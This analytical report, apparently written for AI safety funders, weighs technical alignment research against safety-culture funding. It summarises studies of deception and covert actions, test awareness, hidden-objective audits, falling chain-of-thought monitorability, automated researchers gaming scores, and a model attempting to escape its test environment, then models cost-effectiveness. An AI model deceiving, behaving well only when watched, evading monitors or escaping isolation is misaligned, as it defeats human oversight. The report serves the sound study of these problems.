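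Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Deception fell by a much smaller proportion, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent, in conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT.

One possible reason is that the training also made the models better at noticing tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited a model's reasoning to remove the thought that it was being tested, and rarer when they added that thought. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore be due to the models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

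Related training reached products quickly. Apollo published its first demonstration of scheming in several developers' models in December 2024, and by August 2025 OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit its limits instead of pretending to have finished a task. OpenAI had a commercial reason to move quickly, because customers dislike being lied to about whether their code works.

Results on the 2026 models are mixed. Apollo tested Astra for three days before its release, using a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

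The next model, the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. Evidently, the company can reduce deception in one model but has no method for keeping it low from one model to the next.

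### Auditing a model before release

Audits look for bad tendencies that ordinary tests miss. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim, which was to do whatever it believed automated graders liked. Four teams that did not know the aim tried to discover it. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

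Anthropic published that study in March 2025 and included a broad alignment audit in its report on Claude Opus 4 in May. By September it was using interpretability in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more. Adoption took only months because the people who developed the method worked for the company that used it.

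Outside organizations took longer. Apollo started in May 2023 and first contributed to a developer's safety report 15 months later, in August 2024. By July 2026 it had contributed to 16 reports, 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Its most alarming finding was that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any model Apollo had previously studied. Apollo advised against releasing that version, according to Anthropic's report, and Anthropic released a later one.

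These audits, like the tests for deception, are becoming less reliable because models can recognize that they are being tested. In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it found in Meta's Muse Spark the highest rate of test awareness it had observed. Interpretability might avoid this problem, as the Sonnet 4.5 audit suggests. But Open Philanthropy judged in 2025 that interpretability still had limited practical uses and had seldom outperformed methods that don't examine a model's internals.

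### Reading a model's reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can check this reasoning for signs of misconduct. In early 2025 OpenAI's researchers showed that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating at programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. Developers had built reasoning models to be more capable, so the opportunity to monitor their reasoning for safety was a by-product.

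OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) measured how well monitoring a model's reasoning works, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In one kind of evaluation, a model is given a hint, and the monitor must detect from the reasoning whether the hint changed the answer. In another, human experts list the possible ways to solve a mathematical problem, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. In a third, the monitor must predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. In almost every setting, monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and answers. OpenAI found that most leading models were "fairly monitorable" and that two large reinforcement learning runs had not materially reduced monitorability, but it warned that larger runs might.

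That reassurance lasted less than nine months, until the Astra system card reported in September 2026 that the model was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes it writes almost no reasoning. The gap with earlier models narrows when Astra's reasoning is long. In practice, OpenAI uses a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions. That kind of monitor also did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, while a monitor that sees only actions did better on Astra.

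Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may also have grown about tenfold. When OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

Astra behaves better than its predecessor in other respects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. However, this drop is less reassuring if the monitor has less to read.

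OpenAI does not know why monitorability fell. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more thinking between written words, alarmed safety experts. They worried less about Astra than that other developers might follow it and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its own reasoning, which grew during reinforcement learning.

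The method's adoption also depended on more than research. OpenAI was already monitoring its employees' coding agents and many training runs, but it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use only after the Hugging Face attack, about 18 months after the early experiments. Preserving the method will also require sacrifices. In December OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". A developer can accept this tax without any new science if it is willing to. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, so a funder has reason to discount such a promise unless outsiders can check it.

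### How much would have happened anyway

The last column of this table is a rough judgement about each method's history if no donor had paid for outside work.

| Method | Who did the work | From first result to use | On 2026 models | Without outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind | 4.5 years | Standard, but rewards whatever graders like | Nearly the same |
| Training against deception | OpenAI, with Apollo's tests | About 8 months | Uneven; test awareness clouds the results | Probably later, with weaker tests |
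| Audits by developers | Mainly Anthropic | About 2 months | In use; test awareness is a growing problem | Mostly the same |
| Tests by outsiders | Apollo and others | 15 months | As above | Much less |
| Monitoring of reasoning | OpenAI and other developers | 18 months to full coverage | Clearly weaker on Astra | Nearly the same |

Interpretability offers a natural test of what funding outside researchers adds, because they and a developer reached the same result almost simultaneously. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can recognise. An independent group led by Hoagy Cunningham published a study applying them to language models in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own in October. If the independent group had not been funded, the field would have had this finding weeks later and without independent confirmation.

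Donors played a larger part in the tools that followed. Manifund gave Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, its first funding of $2,500, and gave the researcher Joseph Bloom $25,000 for six months' work. DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's software, and Bloom released a widely used library and worked with DeepMind. Developers have little reason to build good free tools for everyone else, so a grant is most likely to add something in this type of work. But wide use of a tool doesn't necessarily mean that it lowers risk. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after a simpler technique did better at spotting harmful requests.

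Manifund chose these examples for a fundraising appeal, so they illustrate what a good grant looks like but don't show how often one occurs. Its measure of success is also weak. It values its $143,000 for the research group Timaeus at $7.6 million because Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million. This shows only that a bigger funder liked the same people. Manifund acknowledges that its $335,000 for Apollo came after $2 million from others, so Apollo would probably have existed without Manifund's money.

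Outside funding made the clearest difference where the work had to be independent of the developer. OpenAI could have written its own tests for deception, as Anthropic did, but a developer cannot give an outside opinion on its own model. Apollo could also refuse to assess Opus 4.6 in a way that an employee could not. In the study of training against deception, OpenAI did most of the model training, while Apollo led the evaluations and found much of the evidence for the result's limits.

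The boundary between inside and outside money is also less clear than it appears in the table. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* pools more than $10 million from four companies and several philanthropists for independent research. Anthropic pays fellows to do safety research, and one group released a method that other researchers can use to trace how a model reaches an answer. Anthropic describes other work from the programme as a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards. Without a grant, a promising young researcher may therefore take a developer's fellowship rather than be unemployed.

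### What research costs

A year of research by an experienced specialist costs at least five times as much as a year by an independent beginner. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, or $270,000 a year assuming 1,800 working hours. Apollo's early grants come to a similar figure, about $290,000 for each of its eight founding staff.

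| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher, one year | $50,000 | Manifund's six-month grant to Bloom in 2023, doubled |
| Experienced researcher, one year | $270,000 | Hourly rate in Chen and colleagues |
| A benchmark for hazardous knowledge | $190,000 | Manifund grant in 2024, mainly for consultants |
| Typical research grant | $50,000 to $5 million | Open Philanthropy's range in 2025, with projects lasting 6 months to 2 years |
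| AI researcher, 1,800 hours, April 2026 | $40,000 | Anthropic's $22 an hour, including training |
| AI researcher, 1,800 hours, August 2026 | $7,200 | About $4 an hour, excluding training |

At these rates, $10 million buys about 37 years of experienced researchers' time, not counting offices, managers and computing. Computing may be a small expense or the dominant one. An experiment on a small public model takes half an hour on one rented chip and costs a few dollars, whereas work on the training of a leading model needs resources that only developers have. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries, so the price of outside research is probably rising.

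### AI systems as safety researchers

Automation could change the cost of technical safety research far more than any salary trend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described nine copies of Claude working on how to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had spent a week recovering 23 percent of the possible improvement. The copies of Claude recovered 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But their best method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale product.

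Chen and colleagues' August study was much broader. It covered ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each one, the procedure was as follows:

1. AI agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five automated researchers, all running Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods in parallel and shared their results.
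3. A monitor read the code for each method and rejected it if it used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The automated researcher trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks and disqualified any method that significantly harmed general ability.

The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

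share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 percent but the geometric mean is 40 percent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

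Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods also improved results on a benchmark that the automated researchers never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a human comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

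Five automated researchers working for the full 48 hours cost at most $960 in model use, while one human proposal cost up to $1,200. But the comparison favors the automated researchers, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, and the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. On deception, the human ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average, against 85 percent for Claude. However, Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one, which implies that the best human idea closed well over half the gap without any trial runs.

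A further experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72 percent. This is a clear improvement on the failure in April, but the score covers only those ten failures, while Anthropic's normal training has to deal with everything else as well.

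Several limits matter to a funder:

- The method needs a benchmark. It cannot work on failures that nobody has noticed, or on those too rare to measure.
- The researchers did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the stage at which Astra's reasoning became easier for it to control.
- The automated researchers relied heavily on published human work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used a single known technique.
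- They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting a method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitors caught these, but a more determined cheat might get past them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper problem. Much of alignment research consists of judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a set of tests justifies trusting a new model. An automated research programme could make the same mistake throughout, in work that looks convincing to both people and other AI systems. The developer would then believe it had an adequate method when it did not. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author who doubts that AI can simply take over alignment research, now leads Resolution, which is receiving the field's largest grant.

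### Cheaper methods and scarcer adoption

If research becomes cheaper, each dollar buys more of it, which favours funding research. But an adequate method is then also more likely to exist anyway, and if it does, the main constraint is whether developers use it. The table shows both effects in the invented one-developer example from the theory section. Gains are increases in the chance of a safe outcome, and the first row repeats the original figures.

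| Invented case, $10 million each | Research gains | Culture gains |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation (T = 0.5) | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| Research three times cheaper, T still 0.5 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Research three times cheaper, T already 0.8 | 0.0030 | 0.0090 |

The second row describes a funder who can use automation before it has changed the field, and the two kinds of spending are then equally effective. In the third row, automation has already raised T, the chance that an adequate method exists. Assuming that research closes a constant share of the remaining distance, $10 million of research now gains only 0.0075 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0030. Culture spending achieves more because there is more likely to be a method to adopt. It still raises C, the chance of adopting a method, by 0.01 and H, the chance of holding back without one, by 0.005, so it gains 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0090, which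 is again 3 times the gain from research.

The third row is more plausible for the ten failures in Anthropic's study than for the dangers that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Developers own the models, have the computing power and want products that do not lie or fall for tricks, so they will probably automate research on such failures without help. Anthropic has also published its research software, which lets outsiders repeat the work cheaply but makes a grant for it less necessary.

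T may hardly change for failures without a benchmark. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from producing ideas to evaluating them. If it does, a funder could get more from new benchmarks, tests that the automated researchers never see, and people who check their conclusions than from more proposals. This work is still expensive because it needs experienced people. The $190,000 for one benchmark would pay for almost 200 full automated searches at the August price, excluding the cost of training.

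## Cost-effectiveness estimates and the studies that could decide the question

Nobody appears to have published an estimate comparing funding for safety culture at AI developers with funding for technical research. Existing models cover programmes that train safety researchers, or how much society should spend on AI safety in total. Expert surveys mostly cover which technical subjects to study. Funders therefore have to rely on rough judgements, though several kinds of study could replace some of these with measurements.

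### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned the most detailed model in 2023. The model measures research in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work done now, rather than later, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which is an AI model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. Other work is weighted relative to this standard. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a research scientist's, and an hour of a PhD student's counts as a tenth of a research scientist's hour.

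QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral covers the 60 years after the programme starts. The programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who become scientists work from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the programme produces 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

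The full model adds more realistic assumptions in steps. This table gives QARYs per million dollars after each step for a ten-day fellowship for high-school students (Atlas), a summer course for undergraduates (MLSS), a student group at a leading university, and research stipends for undergraduates.

| Programme | Cost and numbers only | With career paths | With ability and relevance | With productivity, dropout and time discount |
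|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

For comparison, the Center estimated that paying a talented scientist $500,000 to research trojans (hidden triggers planted in a model) for a year produces 170 QARYs per million dollars.

The final step cuts the estimate for stipends by a factor of about 50, mainly because the Center values research 20 percent less for each year of delay. At that rate, work done ten years from now is worth 11 percent of the same work today. The student group ranks first if the discount is very high and joint last if it is very low. The Center calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses", and the estimate for the scientist depends just as heavily on two others, that this person is ten times as able as the average researcher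 and that trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the scientist is only three times as able, the estimate falls from 170 to 51.

A high average return in the model may not extend to a large grant. The Center credited a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference with 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, 170 times the figure for the scientist. A funder could not expect the same return from spending $10 million on such events.

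The Center counted only benefits to technical research in this model, so safety culture has no value in it. A programme that persuaded a developer to use an existing method, for example, would score zero. The model also doesn't estimate how much a QARY reduces the risk of a catastrophe. A funder can use it to compare research programmes, but not to decide between funding research and funding safety culture.

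### Economic models

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much a benevolent planner would pay to remove the risk of extinction from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as a whole. In its baseline, AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year. If the risk of extinction rises steadily with consumption, the planner would give up almost all consumption every year to remove it. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero percent of the world economy, so the paper concludes that underinvestment is colossal.

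That conclusion is about the value of safety, not how much safety additional funding would buy. The planner in the model pays a known price for guaranteed safety, whereas a funder pays for a small and uncertain reduction in risk. The argument supports spending more on both technical research and safety culture, but it doesn't show which is more cost-effective.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is closer to this comparison because it compares safety research with slowing down. A developer can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research. In one case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid progress. Using that computing power for safety research early comes within 0.91 percentage points of the best tested rule that also allows cuts to capability research.

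In Gan's model of a race, by contrast, a common speed limit did far better than extra safety work. This may partly be because *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes the services customers lose when the finished system arrives later, which counts against slowing down. Both models divide computing power according to fixed rules, so they cannot estimate what it would cost an outsider to make a real company follow such a rule, which is most of what a funder of safety culture would want to know.

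### What experts and grantmakers prefer

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists for its *Expert Survey* to rate 105 research areas by importance and tractability. Each specialist rated only some of the areas. According to the abstract, promising areas included tests for particular dangerous capabilities, the oversight of AI agents, and the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow. All 105 areas were technical, so the survey did not compare safety culture with technical research.

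In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security ran a broader survey of attendees before the event. They asked how large the risk was, when advanced AI would arrive and how the field should divide its resources. Among the 59 people who agreed to publish their answers, the median estimate of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a reader argued that memos written for the summit could have influenced the answers on priorities. An organiser accepted that this effect was real, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. A survey like this can show what leaders in the field want to fund, but it doesn't include estimates of what $10 million would achieve, and many of the respondents presumably work for organisations that would receive the money.

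Funders' priorities have a similar limitation. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 areas in its call for technical research and starred its favourites, but a call for technical research naturally leaves out safety culture. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes concentrating on delaying or preventing an uncontrolled superintelligence, and looking for technical work ambitious enough to apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. This gives a reason to prefer some research over other research, but no estimate of the return.

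Grantmakers' accounts of their work are better evidence of what additional funding would achieve. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding. He added that when the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. At least at the time, that would make the return on extra research money lower than the record of past grants suggests.

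In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and expects them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. At $1 billion, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million a year on average. A $500,000 culture programme may take as long to investigate as a $10 million research grant. If grantmakers' time is scarcer than money, estimates that count only the grant budget will make small culture grants look more cost-effective than they are.

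### Testing the break-even condition

The model from the theory section allows a rough comparison based on the evidence. Funding research is more cost-effective when T′(C − H) is larger than T·C′ + (1 − T)·H′, where T is the chance that an adequate method exists, C is the chance that the developer adopts it if it exists, and H is the chance that the developer holds back if it doesn't. T′, C′ and H′ are the increases in these chances from spending $10 million, assuming a single developer. All six starting values are judgements, some better supported by evidence than others.

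- T = 0.3. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, as doubting that the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. For less advanced systems, T may be much higher.
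- C = 0.6. Developers adopted training against deception within months. However, Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say developers have many times not deployed safeguards on their internal models.
- H = 0.1. OpenAI has paused training for days or weeks, but no developer has clearly waited for a method that did not exist.
- T′ = 0.00048. Philanthropic funding and Anthropic's safety compute together come to about $3 billion a year. If doubling that would raise T by 0.1, then $10 million, which is 0.0048 of a doubling, raises it by 0.00048.
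- C′ = 0.004. The programme has a one-in-ten chance of working, well below the third of English intensive care units that gained something from theirs. If it works, it removes 10 percent of the developer's failures to adopt a method, similar to the 9.4 percent fall in injuries after Californian inspections. That would raise C by 0.04, and a tenth of 0.04 is 0.004.
- H′ = 0, because there is almost no evidence that outsiders have made a developer more willing to hold back.

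With these values, research raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.00048 × 0.5 = 0.00024. Culture raises it by 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012, five times as much. Most of this difference arises because research is less neglected, so $10 million adds little to the $3 billion the field already spends. If research received about $600 million a year and doubling that amount still raised T by 0.1, the two would raise the chance equally.

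The table changes one input at a time. Culture's lead is the gain from funding safety culture divided by the gain from funding technical research, so research is ahead wherever the lead is below 1. The ranges are also judgements.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Culture's lead from one end to the other | Research moves ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, a method exists | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 13 | T is below 0.06 |
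| C, the developer adopts it | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 22 to 0.8 | C is above 0.88 |
| H, the developer holds back | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 4.3 to 8.3 | Not in this range |
| Rise in T from doubling research spending | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 25 to 1.7 | Not in this range |
| Value of this research grant relative to a typical one | 1 | 0.2 to 10 | 25 to 0.5 | It is more than 5 times as good |
| Share of the research grant that replaces the developer's money | 0 | 0 to 0.9 | 5 to 50 | Not in this range |
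| Chance that the culture programme works | 1 in 10 | 0 to 1 in 3 | 0 to 17 | It is below 1 in 50 |
| Failures to adopt that a working programme removes | 10% | 5% to 30% | 2.5 to 15 | Not in this range |
| Change in H from the culture programme | 0 | −0.002 to +0.002 | Net harm to 11 | H falls by more than 0.0014 |
| Share of the culture grant that replaces the developer's money | 0 | 0 to 0.9 | 5 to 0.5 | It is above 0.8 |

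Six of the ten inputs can reverse the ranking. The chance that a culture programme works is the most important, because no one has measured it at an AI developer and reasonable people could estimate it at above or below 1 in 50. A funder who believes outsiders cannot change a company's habits should fund research, whatever the other inputs are.

The quality of individual grants may matter as much as the choice between research and culture. In the Center for AI Safety's model, the best of the four student programmes produced 72 times as many QARYs per dollar as the worst. If research grants vary even a fraction as much, a grantmaker who chooses well could overcome culture's fivefold lead. Culture grants probably vary widely too, but funders have had much less practice telling good ones from bad.

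The result for C matches the English hospital results, since a developer that already adopts nearly every method has few failures left to remove. When T is close to zero, there is rarely a method to adopt, and the starting values assume that culture spending does nothing for H, so the two kinds of spending are nearly equal in cost-effectiveness. Even a very small rise in H from culture spending would then make it the more cost-effective option again. Anyone who shares Hubinger's concern about superintelligence may think T is that low.

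With T at 0.3, the developer is more likely than not to face a decision about holding back. False reassurance that lowers H by only 0.0014 therefore cancels most of the benefit of a rise in C nearly three times as large.

Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of changing several together. Suppose there are four developers, three careful (C = 0.8) and one careless (C = 0.2), that all four must be safe, and that the careless one refuses to take part in the culture programme. Research then gains 0.00048 × (0.8³ × 0.2 − 0.1⁴), about 0.000049. A careful developer has half as many failures to remove as one with C = 0.6, so C′ falls to 0.002. Funding culture at one careful developer gains 0.3 × 0.8² × 0.2 × 0.002, about 0.000077, only 1.6 times the gain from research. If the programme's chance of working is also 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10, research gains more.

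### Six studies and the inputs they measure

| Study | Input it measures | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety programme introduced team by team in random order | C′ | Senior managers, team leaders and whoever keeps the incident logs |
| Planted hazards | C, and H if the right response is to stop | A few managers and security staff, who keep it secret from everyone else |
| Audits at random times | C, and how far the expectation of an audit raises it | A developer that grants standing access |
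| Incidents coded by independent raters | How often C and T fall short | Developers, who hold the full records |
| Tracing which published methods developers adopt | C, and the speed of adoption | Nobody for the public evidence, engineers for the rest |
| Forecasts conditional on a grant | T′, C′ and H′ | The funder and a panel of forecasters |

A developer could introduce a safety programme gradually, as England did with its infection programme, but choose at random which teams start first. With 80 teams, for example, 20 could start every six weeks. Researchers would compare results from the same week for teams that had started and teams still waiting. A new model or a public scandal would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison much.

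The main danger is that engineers share code and move between projects, so waiting teams may pick up the new habits early and make the programme look less effective than it is. Trained teams may also report more incidents, so the researchers should take their counts from automatic logs instead of staff reports. The trial would provide little evidence about H′, because an ordinary team does not decide whether the company stops training a model, and any developer that agreed to take part would probably be one of the more careful ones.

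Researchers can plant hazards to test what people do rather than what they report. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. An AI developer could insert a false alert that an agent had reached the internet during an isolated test, much like the real alert at OpenAI on 27 June, and record whether the person on call paused the test. If half of untrained staff responded correctly and a programme raised this to 65 percent, researchers would need about 167 planted alerts in each group to detect the difference reliably.

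So many false alarms could do harm by teaching staff that alerts are usually drills. People who suspect a drill may also behave better. Pausing a test for an hour is a small sacrifice, so the result would mostly measure C. Measuring H the same way would require convincing executives that a major launch was at stake, which would be difficult to arrange and even more difficult to justify.

In a random audit, an inspector with standing access would pick teams and dates at random and check whether the required isolation and monitoring were in place. The share of checks passed would estimate C without relying on anyone to report a problem. To test whether audits change behaviour, the developer could tell some teams to expect monthly inspections and others to expect yearly ones. The results could mislead if inspectors check only what is easy to see, such as whether a monitor is running, and not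 whether anyone reads its output. A company that can limit access, as Anthropic did with METR, can also keep the worst cases out of the sample.

Independent coding would improve on this comparison's rough classification of the 2026 failures. At least two raters would read each full record, with the company's name removed, and decide separately whether a known precaution would have prevented the incident. They would then measure how far they agree beyond chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 cases, and each decides that a known precaution would have prevented 70 of the 100 incidents. They would agree by chance in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of cases. Their agreement above chance is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 52 percent of the maximum possible, which is only moderate.

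High agreement between raters would not correct for a biased set of cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company will disclose incidents in which a model departs from its instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that any employee can flag an incident, and OpenAI's investigators then consider whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has no fixed timetable for complex ones. The most serious incidents may therefore appear last. OpenAI warns against using the reports to judge how often such behaviour occurs, so raters would need a random sample from the developer's whole log.

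Outsiders could start tracing adoption without anyone's permission. They would fix a list of, say, 100 safety methods published in one year and have independent experts rate each one's usefulness, so that developers aren't faulted for ignoring useless methods. After one and two years, they would search developers' safety reports for each method and interview engineers in confidence. The search would miss any methods that developers use but don't mention, and would credit the wrong people for any that developers invented themselves before they were published elsewhere.

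The funder could add an experiment to this by paying engineers to help developers apply a random half of the methods. If developers adopted those methods more often than the other half, the difference would show how much practical help raises C. Such help is a third option, separate from safety culture and new research, and it could be more cost-effective than either.

Conditional forecasts are the cheapest of the six. A funder would ask forecasters for the chance that, for example, two developers will use a certain method by the end of 2027, both with and without a grant. The difference is an estimate of the grant's effect. But forecasters may take the grant as a sign that the project is promising, and so give a higher chance with the grant even if they think the money changes nothing. The funder can avoid this by choosing at random between applications it considers equally good, and telling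 the forecasters that it will choose this way.

Forecasters also cannot estimate T′ directly. The starting value in the comparison, 0.00048, is about a twentieth of a percentage point, and nobody can reliably tell a 30 percent chance from a 30.05 percent one. Forecasters would have to predict intermediate results instead, and someone would still have to judge how much those results raise T.

The four studies that depend on a developer's cooperation would mostly improve estimates of C and C′, so T′ would remain a guess. A funder who ran them might compare a carefully measured effect of culture with an optimistic assumption about research, or might prefer culture merely because the data on it were better.

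### How many incidents a trial needs

A trial of a culture programme has to count near misses because it would need an impossible number of catastrophes. Suppose that the programme reduces the rate of incidents by 20 percent, and that the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. If both groups do the same amount of work, and A and B are the numbers of incidents in the control and programme groups, the trial needs

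1/A + 1/B = (ln 0.8)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)²

If B is 0.8 × A, this gives about 355 incidents in the control group and 284 in the other group, 639 in total. A study could realistically record that many near misses within months. Some near misses begin the way a catastrophe might, with an agent escaping its isolation or an alert that nobody acts on, but a programme that prevents near misses may not prevent the worst cases.

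To detect a smaller reduction of 10 percent, close to the effect of the Californian inspections, the trial would need far more incidents, about 1,490 in the control group and 1,340 in the treatment group.

The trial would also need to be larger if incidents cluster by team, because 20 incidents in one badly run team provide less information than 20 spread over many. Suppose that an average untrained team has 20 incidents during the trial and that teams' true rates typically differ from the average by 25 percent. The variance of the control group's count is then 1 + 20 × 0.25² = 2.25 times what it would be without clustering, and detecting a 20 percent reduction takes about 38 teams in each group and almost 1,400 incidents in all. Even with unlimited incidents from each team, the trial would need at least 20 teams in each group, or about 79 if teams' rates typically differ from the average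 by 50 percent. Comparing each team with its own earlier record, as a staged introduction allows, would reduce these numbers.

Developers seem to have enough incidents for the simplest trial, which needs 639. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Even 10,000 cases would be almost 16 times as many as the trial needs.

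But most of those incidents would be of little use in a trial of safety culture. According to Mills's unnamed sources, the incidents include unsuccessful attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the company. In one experiment where the task was impossible without escaping the test environment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, Anthropic could produce 355 incidents by running the experiment about 24,000 times, but the count would reflect the model's behavior rather than the staff's.

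Incidents also vary in severity. *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated all of these escape attempts as low in severity because the model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done. The same model took potentially harmful actions in about half the runs of a simulation in which it appeared to have access to a public software registry. A trial that counted both kinds of incident equally could show a large improvement even if only the harmless ones had become rarer.

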